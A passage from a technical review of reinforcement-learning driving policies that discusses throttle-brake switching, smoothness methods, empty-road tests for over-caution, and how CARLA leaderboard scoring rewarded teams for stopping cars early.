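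Penalties with a threshold have a related weakness. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a comfort penalty of up to 0.05 points when jerk exceeds 5 m/s³, and similar fixed penalties for accelerations above 3 m/s². The jerk penalty does not grow beyond its threshold, so a jerk of 80 m/s³ incurs the same penalty as one of 6. A car that will exceed the threshold anyway therefore can't reduce this penalty by driving more gently.

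### Robots that need only two commands

Seyde and colleagues tested how well a learned controller can perform using only extreme commands. They used four training algorithms: PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2, which learns from camera images. None of the tasks involved driving. They came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots, and included swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, and making two-legged and four-legged robots walk or run.

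These algorithms normally draw each command from a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution that covers the whole range. Seyde and colleagues replaced it with a choice between the minimum and maximum commands. The two-valued policies generally scored about as well as the Gaussian ones. They did worse where large commands were penalized, and in a few other cases, such as DreamerV2 on the finger task.

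The Gaussian policies could use any command, but many also settled on the extremes, most clearly on the finger, walker and four-legged tasks. To check that this was a property of the finished policies, Seyde and colleagues trained copies that could output only the two extremes. These performed well on every task except the humanoid, so the originals had made little use of the values in between.

On the cart-and-pole task, by contrast, the Gaussian policy used extreme commands to swing the pole up and commands near zero to keep it upright, much as a car in theory should once it has reached its target speed. This task does penalize large commands. The two-valued policy also kept the pole up, but it continued to incur the penalty because it had no small commands to use.

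Extreme switching barely lowers these robots' scores because their inertia smooths the motion, just as a car's mass reduces the ripple in its speed to 0.4 m/s. Seyde and colleagues expected the two-valued policies to cope worse with sensor noise, delays and dropped signals, but found similar performance. The scores leave out problems that switching would cause in a real vehicle, including wear and passenger discomfort.

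They also penalized the square of each command and its change from the previous command in the walker and four-legged robot tasks. This made the commands smaller and smoother, but the four-legged robot did worse on the original task, and both robots became only slightly more robust to disturbances.

Penalties did more harm when rewards were sparse, meaning that the robot received none until it had done much of the task. In sparse-reward versions of the pole and walker tasks, the Gaussian policies learned to keep their commands small and ended with a return of zero. The two-valued policies solved the tasks because they could not reduce the penalty by using smaller commands. In a car, a penalty for using the throttle would strengthen the incentive to stay parked.

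### A race car with both faults

A policy trained on a simulated race track with no other cars both braked needlessly and switched rapidly between throttle and brake. In *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and Sun (2024) trained the policy to drive an electric saloon around an 860-metre track with five corners. They used TD3, which follows the slope of a value network as described above. The policy issued 100 commands a second. Its reward at each step was the car's speed along the track in m/s, with a penalty of 100 for leaving the track, driving the wrong way or exceeding the tyres' grip.

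The TD3 policy braked continuously in corners and took them more slowly than the tyres' grip required. In three of the five corners, its throttle, brake and steering commands also changed rapidly. Its best lap took 47.28 seconds.

Wang and colleagues attribute the slowness to the grip penalty, because it discourages the policy from approaching the limit. Their alternative, action mapping, doesn't need the penalty. If a command would exceed the available grip, the mapping scales it down to the limit, keeping the ratio of throttle or brake to steering the same. With the mapping, TD3 lapped in 36.94 seconds and its commands were much smoother.

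Exceeding the grip limit brought a 100-point penalty and ended the training episode. The early ending probably did more than the penalty to keep the car away from the limit. At 20 m/s the car earned 20 points per step, so the penalty equalled the reward from five steps, or a twentieth of a second of driving. Ending the episode forfeited about 2,000 points of future reward, given the paper's discount factor of 0.99.

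The choice of algorithm seems to matter too. A PPO policy trained with the same penalty had a best lap time of 39.67 seconds, which the mapping reduced to 37.76. That is a 5% reduction, compared with 22% for TD3, which suggests that TD3 handled the penalty badly.

Wang and colleagues do not separately explain the rapid switching. The abrupt grip limit is a plausible cause, because the reward rises with speed right up to that limit and is lost beyond it. The mapping may have smoothed the commands without training the network to output moderate ones. On a second, harder track, the network still output full throttle in two corners near the grip limit, and the mapping reduced this to partial throttle.

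### Penalties on changing the command

Many designers add a comfort term to the reward. The one in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) averages acceleration, steering rate and jerk, each divided by its maximum. The maximum jerk is the maximum acceleration, 8 m/s², divided by the time step. With 0.1-second steps that is 80 m/s³, so the car that alternates between +4 and −4 m/s² would receive the full jerk penalty. An uncomfortable jerk of 4 m/s³ would receive only a twentieth of that penalty.

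Ahn and colleagues warn that reward penalties on command changes can even increase oscillation when rewards are sparse, according to earlier work. They leave the reward alone and add the penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises when it updates the policy:

loss = usual loss + (k/K) × λ × |a(s) − a(s′)|².

Here a(s) and a(s′) are the policy's commands in one state and the next, k is the number of training steps so far, K is the total number of steps, and λ is the penalty's final weight. The weight starts at zero and grows steadily, so the policy can learn the task before it has to become smooth.

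Across five simulated control tasks and two algorithms, this method lowered the score for high-frequency changes by 63% on average without generally reducing the return. Increasing the penalty gradually mattered most on a four-legged robot trained with SAC. The return was 3,656 without the penalty, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start, and 4,251 with the gradual increase. With the gradual increase, the commands were about twice as rough as under the constant penalty, but still only a quarter as rough as without a penalty.

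Other methods penalise a policy for responding differently to any two similar states. Ahn and colleagues found that this reduces return more when the smoothing is strong, because some small differences in state require different commands. Their penalty compares only consecutive states, yet it still reduced sensitivity to noise. To help explain this, they prove that if two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both commands towards the command in that next state, and so towards each other.

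None of these tasks involved driving, but *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) applied a smoothness penalty to a car on a simulated highway. The penalty removed the abrupt, oscillating sideways movements, but the lane changes still varied widely in length and were often too sudden.

### Holding each command for longer

A policy switches less often if it has to keep each command for several steps. Liang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control*, hold each command for three steps. They train the value network on the reward collected over the same three steps, so its predictions match how the car acts. They also add a small penalty on changes between commands.

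Tests in the CARLA simulator required emergency braking from 60 km/h for a crossing pedestrian. The standard TD3 policy and the smoothed one, both trained with help from a human expert, avoided the pedestrian every time. The smoothed policy had 51% less jerk during braking and a 5% longer average time to collision, so the standard policy's extra jerk gave no measurable safety benefit in these tests.

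The difference was larger in an overtaking test, where the car had to pass two slow vehicles in a narrow lane. The standard policy failed every time and the smoothed one always succeeded. Liang and colleagues then tested each part alone. The success rate was 50% with held commands, 60% with the smoothness penalty, and 65% with the change to the value network. The last result suggests that the success came partly from better predictions, not only from smoother commands.

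Holding each command for longer does not always improve the return. In a task where the policy splits power between a vehicle's fuel cell and its battery, the return rose from −2,179 without holding to −1,393 when each command was held for three steps, then fell to −2,387 with five. The longer a policy holds a command, the later it reacts to a change.

### Commanding jerk or a path instead of the pedals

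*Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) compares policies that command acceleration directly with policies that command jerk in PufferDrive, a simulator based on recorded traffic. PufferDrive's standard policy picks from a fixed grid of 7 accelerations and 13 steering rates, and can go from full braking to full throttle in 0.1 seconds. After training, this policy exceeded even the limits of aggressive human driving on more than a quarter of its steps. If the policy commands jerk instead, the simulator adds up the jerk over time to obtain the acceleration, so the acceleration cannot jump from one extreme to the other.

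They tried two ways of keeping the acceleration commands within those limits. Clipping replaces a command outside the limits with the nearest permitted value, as projection does in a safety filter. Suppose the car is accelerating at 1 m/s² and can change that by at most 0.5 m/s² in one step. If the policy chooses from seven evenly spaced values from −4 to 4 m/s², clipping leaves only three different outcomes: 0.5, 1.33 and 1.5 m/s². Their adaptive method instead spreads all seven choices across the permitted range, which gives the policy fine control. The middle choice repeats the previous command whenever that is allowed, so the policy can easily hold its acceleration steady.

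| Commands | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, no comfort limits | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Jerk, no comfort limits | 97.68% | 1.16% | 0.53% |
| Jerk, aggressive limits | 96.39% | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| Acceleration, clipped to aggressive limits | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Acceleration, adaptive, aggressive limits | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Acceleration, adaptive, normal limits | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

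Clipping and the adaptive method removed nearly all the violations, but collisions more than tripled. Few passengers would accept the violent manoeuvres, but in this traffic some of them had been preventing crashes. Jerk commands did slightly worse than acceleration commands. Rothenhäusler and colleagues attribute this to jerk control being harder to learn, since a single jerk command barely changes where the car goes and its effect depends on the car's current acceleration.

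A limit on jerk slows the switching but does not necessarily end it. With a limit of 5 m/s³, a car can still go from full throttle at 4 m/s² to full braking at −4 m/s² in 1.6 seconds. The adaptive policy spent about 74% of its driving between the normal and the aggressive limits for acceleration and braking. Rothenhäusler and colleagues take this as evidence that the limits had not made it over-cautious. It also means the policy was not driving gently, so a comfort term in the reward would still be useful within those limits.

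A policy can also output a path and let a conventional controller operate the pedals. In one version of the system in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, the policy chooses points along the road ahead, and a controller turns the difference between actual and planned speed into an acceleration. The acceleration shrinks with the difference, so the car can settle at a planned speed even if the policy never learns small pedal commands. This works only if successive plans agree, because the controller will follow a planned speed that jumps up and down.

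### Choosing whole manoeuvres

De Cooman and Suykens let the policy choose from a short list of manoeuvres, known as options, which run for several steps under fixed rules. The car can hold its speed and position, speed up or slow down by 2 m/s, change lanes (which takes about five seconds) or make an emergency stop. The first option lets the car keep a steady speed on an empty road, which a two-valued policy cannot do.

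The lane changes became gradual and consistent, but the fixed speed increments were coarse enough to cause visible jumps in speed, which brought back some of the roughness the options were meant to remove. The best version was a hybrid that used options for lane changes and chose its speed from a continuous range. It had the smoothest speed and position in an overtaking test and the highest average reward in training. No version crashed in the simulator, because all of them, including the ordinary continuous policy, had the same safety limits on their commands.

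### When an extreme command is right

Extreme commands are correct when time or distance is short. Shamass trained a policy to bring a simulated cart to rest at a target as quickly as possible. The ideal solution is to apply full thrust one way, then switch once to full thrust the other way. Ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) took 31.6 steps on average, close to the reference of 30.3.

Shamass then changed the training to push commands harder towards the extremes. The policy used at least 90% of full thrust on 99% of its steps, but the cart reached the target in only 2% of tests. The policy had learned to use full thrust but not when to reverse it, which is the difficult part of the task.

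Emergency braking is the equivalent on the road. From 60 km/h, a car that immediately brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 17 metres. If a comfort rule limits jerk to 10 m/s³, the car takes 0.8 seconds to reach that deceleration and needs about 24 metres to stop. A smoothness rule therefore needs an exception for emergencies, such as the emergency stop that De Cooman and Suykens keep available at every step.

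A controller can switch between extremes without being cautious. The robots in the experiments by Seyde and colleagues used extreme commands even though their rewards contained no collision penalty. The race car appears over-cautious because it braked needlessly and took ten seconds longer per lap than the same algorithm with action mapping. Its rapid switching is not evidence of caution, since it could have occurred at any average speed.

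## How can over-caution be tested where there is nothing to hit?

On an empty road, engineers can measure how much a car crawls, stops needlessly or switches between throttle and brake, without estimating crash risk. They can then look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as the shape of the road.

### One kilometre of empty road

The basic test uses a straight, flat, dry road with a speed limit of 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. The road has no other users, parked cars, traffic lights or hedges. The car starts from rest, and the clock stops when the car passes the 1 km mark. A run that takes more than 300 seconds counts as unfinished.

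The road should continue past the mark, because some reward functions make a car slow down just before its destination. A second version of the test, with the destination at the mark, would detect this slowing. The sensors also need a range longer than the car's stopping distance. With one second to react and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 30 metres to stop from 14 m/s, so a car with a clear view of 50 metres does not need to drive below the limit.

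A reference driver that accelerates at 2 m/s² reaches 14 m/s after 7 seconds and 49 metres. It covers the remaining 951 metres in 68 seconds, for a total of about 75 seconds. A policy that accelerates just as hard but settles at 7 m/s takes about 145 seconds.

Most people accelerate more gently than this. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (Huang, Zhang and Peng, 2018) analysed recordings from ordinary drivers, mostly around Ann Arbor, Michigan. On local roads, the acceleration each driver exceeded only 2.5% of the time averaged 1.19 m/s², though these drivers were following another vehicle. A reference driver limited to 1.2 m/s² would take 77 seconds, only 3% longer. On a 100-metre road the same change would add 22%, which is a good reason to use a full kilometre.

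### The reference driver as a formula

The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula widely used to simulate traffic, gives a smoother reference. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, define a driver's acceleration as

a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

The last term makes the driver brake for a vehicle ahead. It compares the actual gap s with the gap s* that the driver wants. On an empty road s is infinite, so the term disappears and leaves the free-road part:

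a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ].

Here v is the current speed, v₀ is the speed the driver wants, and a is the acceleration from rest. The exponent δ sets how early the driver eases off. Acceleration falls linearly with speed when δ = 1, while a very large δ keeps the driver accelerating at the full rate until reaching v₀. Treiber and colleagues expected realistic driving to lie between these extremes and used δ = 4.

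With a = 2 m/s², v₀ = 14 m/s and δ = 4, the driver accelerates at 1.9 m/s² when travelling at 7 m/s and at 0.5 m/s² when travelling at 13 m/s. The kilometre takes 75.4 seconds, half a second longer than with constant acceleration. The formula affects smoothness more than travel time. The simple driver's acceleration drops from 2 m/s² to zero in one step, which is a jerk of 20 m/s³ at ten steps a second. With the formula, jerk stays below 0.35 m/s³ once the car has pulled away.

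The target speed v₀ could come from the posted limit or from human driving. Huang and colleagues found that average free-flow speeds (speeds not limited by congestion) were very close to the limit on local roads. On highways, people drove well above it. *Speed Limit* (He, Nanni and colleagues, 2023) compared one road segment in each of five countries. More than 80% of drivers in free-flowing traffic exceeded the limit on the segments in Italy, Japan and the United States, but only 9.9% did on the one in China.

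The Italian segment had a limit of 50 km/h, although 90 km/h is usual for such roads, and 45% of drivers exceeded the limit by more than 30 km/h. A policy that obeyed the limit there would seem over-cautious compared with human drivers. The limit is therefore the fairer standard for judging over-caution, while human speeds help predict whether the car will hold up traffic.

### Five measures

The thresholds in this table are choices, and a tester should fix them before seeing any results.

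| Measure | How to calculate it | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| Travel-time ratio | The policy's time divided by the reference driver's time | 1 |
| Share of time stationary | Share of steps with a speed below 0.1 m/s | About 0% |
| Near-extreme commands | Share of steps with at least 90% of full throttle or full brake | 0%, if full throttle gives 4 m/s² |
| Reversals per minute | Changes from throttle to brake or back, ignoring commands below 5% of full | 0 |
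| Jerk | Change in acceleration between steps, divided by the step length; report the level exceeded in 5% of steps while moving | Below 0.35 m/s³ |

Jerk is the easiest of these to get wrong. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a set of test routes built on the CARLA simulator. The scoring code was written for ten measurements a second, but the simulator recorded twenty, which made every jerk value wrong by a factor of two. The code also smoothed the data over too short a window, so noise in the acceleration counted as jerk. Scoring the reference driver with the same code first would reveal errors like these.

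Five invented drives along the test road show that the measures have to be read together. The first is by the simple reference driver. In the second, the car settles at 7 m/s. In the third, it drives normally, brakes gently to a stop halfway, stands still for 63 seconds and then drives on. In the fourth, its acceleration switches between +4 and −4 m/s² every tenth of a second while its speed stays around 13.8 m/s. In the last, it drives like the reference but leaves the road after 300 metres.

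| Drive | Mean speed | Time ratio | Stationary | Near-extreme commands | Reversals per minute | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 13.3 m/s | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 m/s³ |
| Crawls | 6.9 m/s | 1.93 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 m/s³ |
| Stops halfway | 6.9 m/s | 1.93 | 43% | 0% | 0.8 | 0 m/s³ |
| Switches | 13.2 m/s | 1.01 | 0% | 91% | about 550 | 80 m/s³ |
| Leaves the road | 12.0 m/s | unfinished | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 m/s³ |

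The crawling car and the one that stops have the same mean speed and zero jerk. The car that leaves the road never finishes but looks good on every other measure, so testers also have to count collisions and road departures, even on an empty road.

The jerk measure excludes time when the car is stopped. If it included that time, the third car could improve its result by standing still for longer. Some public benchmark scores have this weakness.

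### Starting from more than one situation

A car that always starts from rest on a straight road encounters few situations. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a way to test agents in a wider range of situations, with separate tests for safety and performance. The paper applies this method to agents that play Super Mario Bros., not to driving.

A search program first finds one way through a level. Whenever it loses a life, it records the point just before the fatal mistake, then goes back and tries something else. The safety tests put the agent near those points and check whether it survives.

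For the performance tests, a second program repeatedly alters the successful route, keeping variants that score well and reach new parts of the level. The agent then takes over partway along these variants, and the test compares its reward with what the variant would have earned. The variant's reward serves as a benchmark even when nobody knows the best possible score.

Among agents with little training, the safest earned the least reward, as one would expect from an over-cautious agent, but among well-trained agents the safest earned the most. Across all agents and stages of training, the correlation between failure rate and reward was −0.7, so safer agents tended to earn more reward, but not reliably enough for one set of tests to replace the other.

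On the test road, this means starting the car at rest, at 5 m/s and at 14 m/s, both in the centre of the lane and half a metre to one side. In each run, the reference driver starts from the same state as the policy. If a policy holds 14 m/s when it starts at that speed but never reaches it from rest, the problem is in setting off. Tests that start with the car already moving, as nuPlan's do, could miss this.

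### Changing one thing at a time

Seeing a car drive slowly on an empty road isn't enough to identify the cause. The reward may have put no value on speed, the policy's network may predict danger where there is none, the input may be unlike anything in training, or the policy may be unable to hold a steady command. Each cause would make the car respond differently to the same change, so testing that change can help tell them apart.

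| Change | No value on speed | False danger | Unfamiliar input | Cannot hold a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the traffic | Still slow | Speeds up, if traffic set off the alarm | May slow down, if it trained only in traffic | Still uneven |
| Add a harmless distant car | No change | Slows down | May speed up, if emptiness was the unfamiliar part | No change |
| Change the road shape | Slow on every shape | Slows where it expects to leave the road | Slows on shapes missing from training | Uneven on every shape |
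| Hide the view beyond 50 m | No change | May slow down | May slow down | No change |
| Hold 14 m/s with a steady command, then return control | Drifts back to its slow speed | Slows down, most where it predicts danger | Slows down only on unfamiliar roads | Steady at first, then uneven |

These predictions follow from how each cause works, but no study has tested the whole table. The causes can combine, since unfamiliar input may set off a false alarm. If a little extra training on the unfamiliar road restores normal speed there but the car still slows on other new roads, unfamiliarity is the more likely cause.

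Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, explains that it helps when nobody can specify the right output for a single test. The tester instead specifies how the outputs of two related tests should compare. For example, adding a car half a kilometre ahead should change the travel time by less than 1%. Satisfying such a rule is necessary but not sufficient, because a policy that never moves the car would also satisfy this one.

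### Removing the traffic

A tester can delete the traffic in a simulator and run the whole drive again, but has to edit the picture when working with recorded camera images. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased a pedestrian from street scenes and compared what six released driving policies planned for the next 2.5 seconds with and without the pedestrian.

Yang and colleagues scored how much seeing a pedestrian improved safety, on a scale from −1 to 1. This score can separate a policy that avoids pedestrians from one that merely plans to drive a short distance. In scenes with a pedestrian nearby, DiffusionDrive typically planned to drive half as far as the human driver had. It scored 0.06 and human drivers scored 0.57, so little of its caution was a response to the pedestrian. Another policy, AutoVLA, planned to drive as far as the humans did but scored only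 0.02.

As a control, Yang and colleagues darkened the images to look like night, which should not have changed the right plan. On average, this moved every policy's plan further than erasing the pedestrian did. A change in speed after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the policy is responding to danger, unless an irrelevant edit has a smaller effect. The editing also leaves traces in the image, and similar patches pasted onto empty road had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing the pedestrian.

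*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a replay method that replaces the front camera image, keeps every other input fixed and runs the planner again. This isolates the effect of the image, but it can make slowness harder to diagnose. If the recorded car was already braking for a pedestrian, its past speeds still show the braking after the pedestrian is removed from the image. Yang and colleagues partly avoided this by also replacing the recorded speeds with 4 and 8 m/s.

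Removing all the traffic at once can also create an unfamiliar scene. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark which road users had influenced an automated car in recorded scenes, and people marked only 13% of them. The researchers then deleted the rest and tested networks that predict the car's path. The prediction error changed by 25% to 38% on average, sometimes falling, and deleting more road users had a larger effect. Removing vehicles a few at a time would show whether a policy responds to one particular vehicle or to how empty the scene looks.

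### Adding a harmless car

The Intelligent Driver Model also gives a rough estimate of how much a distant car should slow the driver. Suppose a car is 500 metres ahead, moving at the same speed, and the driver wants a gap of 25 metres. The braking term is then (25/500)², or 0.0025, which lowers the steady speed from 14 m/s to 13.99. At 100 metres, the steady speed is still 13.8 m/s. A policy that drops to 10 m/s in either case slows far more than the gap requires.

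*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of LMDrive, one of the eight autopilots it studied. LMDrive merged ahead of an approaching car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When a second car followed 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second car should have made no difference to a vehicle that could merge safely ahead of the first.

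The term "irrational overcaution" describes waiting when conditions allow a safe move. Baidu's Apollo did this in 12.7% of tests at a merge with a yield sign. In lane-change tests, three other autopilots failed to move at any of the traffic spacings tried.

*Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for harmless changes that alter a car's route. The program adds or moves road users only where they should not affect the best path, then checks whether the car still takes that path. Starting from six scenes, it found an average of 63.9 cases in which the Apollo driving system completed the drive by a worse path, compared with 35.4 for the best alternative method. The program compares paths, so a tester would also need to measure travel time to catch a car that takes the right path too slowly.

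Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) found in *Too Afraid to Drive* that planners in Apollo and Autoware could stop permanently because of harmless objects beside an otherwise empty road. These planners followed hand-written rules, so needless stopping does not always come from training.

### Changing the road, the view and the command

A car has a legitimate reason to slow down for a bend only if the bend is tight enough. At 14 m/s, a curve with a radius of 100 metres produces a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², which most passengers would accept. On a turn with a radius of 20 metres, the car must slow to 7.7 m/s to keep sideways acceleration below 3 m/s², but it does not need to stop.

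The tester can also rotate the whole road on the map. This should not change how the car drives, but Li and colleagues mention earlier tests in which autopilots passed in one orientation and failed in another. If a policy drives more slowly on the rotated road than on the original, unfamiliar input is a better explanation than a reward that ignores speed.

Hiding part of the view tests whether the car's caution is proportionate. A car travelling at 14 m/s should keep its speed when everything beyond 50 metres is hidden, but slow to about 10.6 m/s when it can see only 20 metres. This test works only if the policy's input marks the hidden area as unseen, because a list of detected objects is the same whether an area is hidden or empty.

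To test whether a policy can hold a steady command, the tester finds the throttle setting that keeps the car at 14 m/s and applies it directly. If the speed still oscillates, the fault is in a safety filter, a low-level controller or the simulated car. If the speed stays steady, the tester returns control to the policy. A policy that has learned to drive at 7 m/s will gradually slow to that speed, while one that cannot hold a command will start switching between commands at around 14 m/s.

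The test log should include both the policy's output and the command that reached the car. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's standard controller replaced the planner's steering in more than half of frames in some scenarios. When they turned this override off, one planner's success rate fell from 30% to zero and another's did not change. A tester who looked only at the car's motion would have credited the first planner with the controller's steering.

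### Policies that stopped in tight turns

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) report a case whose cause is still unresolved. They trained policies in the PufferDrive simulator on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, using self-play, in which a policy learns by driving among copies of itself. They then tested the policies in CARLA on unseen maps.

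The policies became blocked in 17% of the CARLA scenarios. In some of these, the car pulled out to pass another vehicle, met oncoming traffic and braked, and neither side gave way. In others, the car stopped in the middle of a tight turn even though it had room to continue. Sisask and colleagues suggest that such turns were too different from the ones in training.

Results from Gigaflow, the earlier self-play policy they were trying to match, support this explanation. Gigaflow trained on CARLA maps, and its blockage rate rounds to zero on all three sets of test routes. But its network was also about ten times larger, so the maps were not the only difference.

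The over-caution probably doesn't come from a reward that ignores speed. The policies earned 0.25 points for each waypoint on the route, and a car driving at the speed limit reached one about every five seconds, which works out to about 0.05 points per second. They also got a bonus for moving that was the same at 2.5 m/s as at 14 m/s, but it was worth at most 0.0025 points per second. A car that stood still therefore gave up most of the available reward.

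False danger is harder to rule out. Under the tests' reward settings, the policy lost at least 1 point for touching the edge of the road. Counting only the next waypoint, stopping would score better than continuing if the policy estimated more than a one-in-five chance of touching the edge. An unfamiliar turn could lead to such an estimate, and then both explanations would be right.

The cars also handled differently in CARLA. In PufferDrive, the policy sets acceleration and steering directly, but CARLA simulates a more complex response. A car that turned less sharply than it would have in PufferDrive could end up in an awkward position halfway through a turn. The policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until Sisask and colleagues varied how strongly the car responded to each command during training.

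Rebuilding a troublesome CARLA turn in PufferDrive and a Tartu turn in CARLA would show whether the map or the handling makes the car stop. If the car stops on the CARLA turn in both simulators but drives through the Tartu turn in both, the cause is the map. If it stops on both turns in CARLA but on neither in PufferDrive, the cause is the handling.

The type of network mattered too. Sisask and colleagues trained one policy with a Transformer and another with Deep Sets, a simpler design. The Transformer's blockage rate was less than half that of Deep Sets on each set of routes, even though it trained on 57 years of simulated driving and Deep Sets trained on 630. Both learned on the same map, so unfamiliar roads alone cannot explain how often a policy gets stuck.

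Another of their experiments tested the effect of a single controlled change. In 63 scenarios, two cars approached a junction or roundabout, one of them from a side road with a line where it should give way. Hiding the line from the policy changed which car gave way in only one scenario. The policy avoided collisions without any sign of using the line.

### How many runs are enough

A single run can easily miss an occasional stop. If a fault occurs with probability p in each independent run, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it at least once with probability c, a tester therefore needs

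n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

runs, rounded up. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* uses this formula to decide how often to repeat an action. For a 90% chance of seeing the fault, it gives these numbers:

| How often the fault occurs | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 17% of runs | 13 |
| 10% of runs | 22 |
| 1% of runs | 230 |

Sisask and colleagues ran each route three times because the results varied. Three runs have only a 43% chance of revealing a fault that occurs 17% of the time. But a policy may stop every time on one turn and never on another. In that case, even thirteen runs on one road don't show how the policy will behave on the next, so it is usually better to test many roads a few times each.

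Repeating an identical test is useless if the policy and the simulator always respond the same way. The tester should slightly vary the starting position, speed and road grip, and use the same variations for both versions of a test so that the difference between their results depends less on chance.

Steady crawling takes few runs to find, because a ratio of 1.93 is obvious. But if travel time varies by 3% between runs, a tester needs about 18 runs of each version before a 2% difference is twice its standard error. Similarly, Yang and colleagues could use 51 images to judge how far a policy planned to drive, but needed hundreds to judge whether seeing the pedestrian made its plan safer.

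All these runs test one trained policy. To judge a training method, researchers also need to train several policies from different random starts, because the same method can produce a normal driver one time and a slow one the next.

### What an empty road cannot show

An empty-road test cannot detect caution that only other vehicles trigger. The car in ARC that followed half a kilometre behind its leader might have driven normally with no vehicle ahead. Testing for that fault requires a lead vehicle, as in ARC's paired ordinary and hostile tests.

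A reckless policy passes the empty-road test too. A car that stays in its lane at 14 m/s and ignores everything else matches the reference driver on all five measures. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a green light without having to change speed, and so passes whether or not it noticed the light. They also point out that a car can often pass a safety test by not moving.

Placing a stopped vehicle in the lane 800 metres along the same road makes the test fail both reckless driving and crawling. The reckless car hits the vehicle, while the crawling car stops in time but takes too long to reach it. A competent car braking at 3 m/s² needs 33 metres to stop from 14 m/s, so it can drive at the limit for most of the 800 metres. The stopped vehicle should be missing from some runs, chosen at random, so that a policy cannot pass by learning where to brake.

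## Do driving benchmarks reward a car for standing still?

Researchers usually compare driving policies on public benchmarks rather than on purpose-built empty roads. A benchmark combines safety, progress and sometimes comfort into a score. A poorly designed score can reward a car for stopping, which gives competing teams a reason to make their cars stop.

### CARLA's driving score

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition in the CARLA simulator. Each policy drives a set of routes, about 10 km long on average, with many staged hazards along the way. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the score for a route as

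driving score = route completion × infraction factor.

Route completion is a percentage. The infraction factor starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a number below 1: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

A car that never sets off completes 0% of the route and scores 0, but stopping partway can earn more points than finishing. Suppose a car is halfway along a route and has committed no infractions. If it stops there, it keeps 50 points. If it drives to the end, it scores 60 with one vehicle collision and 36 with two, because each collision cuts the score for the whole route by 40%, including the points from the first half.

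### Where to stop for the highest score

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the best place to stop. They assumed that infractions come at a constant rate. If I is the average infraction factor per kilometre, a car that drives a fraction x of a route of L kilometres scores about

100 × x × I^(xL).

The score is highest if the car stops after −1/ln(I) kilometres, however long the route is. The paper's policy, trained by imitation, had an I of about 0.43, equivalent to hitting 1.65 vehicles per kilometre, so its best stopping point was after 1.18 km. On the official test routes, stopping early raises the score of any policy with I below 0.907, which is equivalent to about two vehicle collisions per route.

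In the competition, the team set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km, because the test routes seemed to contain fewer hazards than the practice ones. The simulator then ended the route once the car had stood still for 180 seconds. On the practice routes, stopping early raised the score of one version of the policy from 0.96 to 5.10, even though it cut the distance completed from 68.5% to 11.5%.

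The winner of the 2024 competition's sensor track also stopped on purpose. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, describe a policy that stops after a set distance, once its steering is nearly straight, so that it doesn't block a junction. They tried several distances on the official test server:

| Distance before stopping | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
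| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

When repeated three times each, the last two settings averaged 5.87 and 5.80, so the difference between them was noise. The winning entry completed 18% of the route distance.

Zimmerlin and colleagues note that none of the good entries completed more than that, and conclude that all of them stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". But a policy that gets stuck also ends its route early, so low completion doesn't prove that a team intended to stop early.

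### What the new rule changed

CARLA's organisers announced that participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving, which they said went against the spirit of the competition. They blamed the exponential infraction factor and replaced it from March 2025 with what they call a linear one, "so that the early stopping strategy will no longer be valid".

According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the new factor is

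1 / (1 + sum of penalties),

where the penalty is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a fixed object, 0.40 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. The sum grows linearly with the number of infractions, but the factor itself still falls along a curve.

The halfway example comes out almost the same under both rules. Stopping still keeps 50 points.

| Vehicle collisions in the second half | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
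|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 60 | 59 |
| Exactly 2 | 36 | 42 |
| 2 on average, varying by chance | 45 | 50 |
| Exactly 3 | 22 | 32 |

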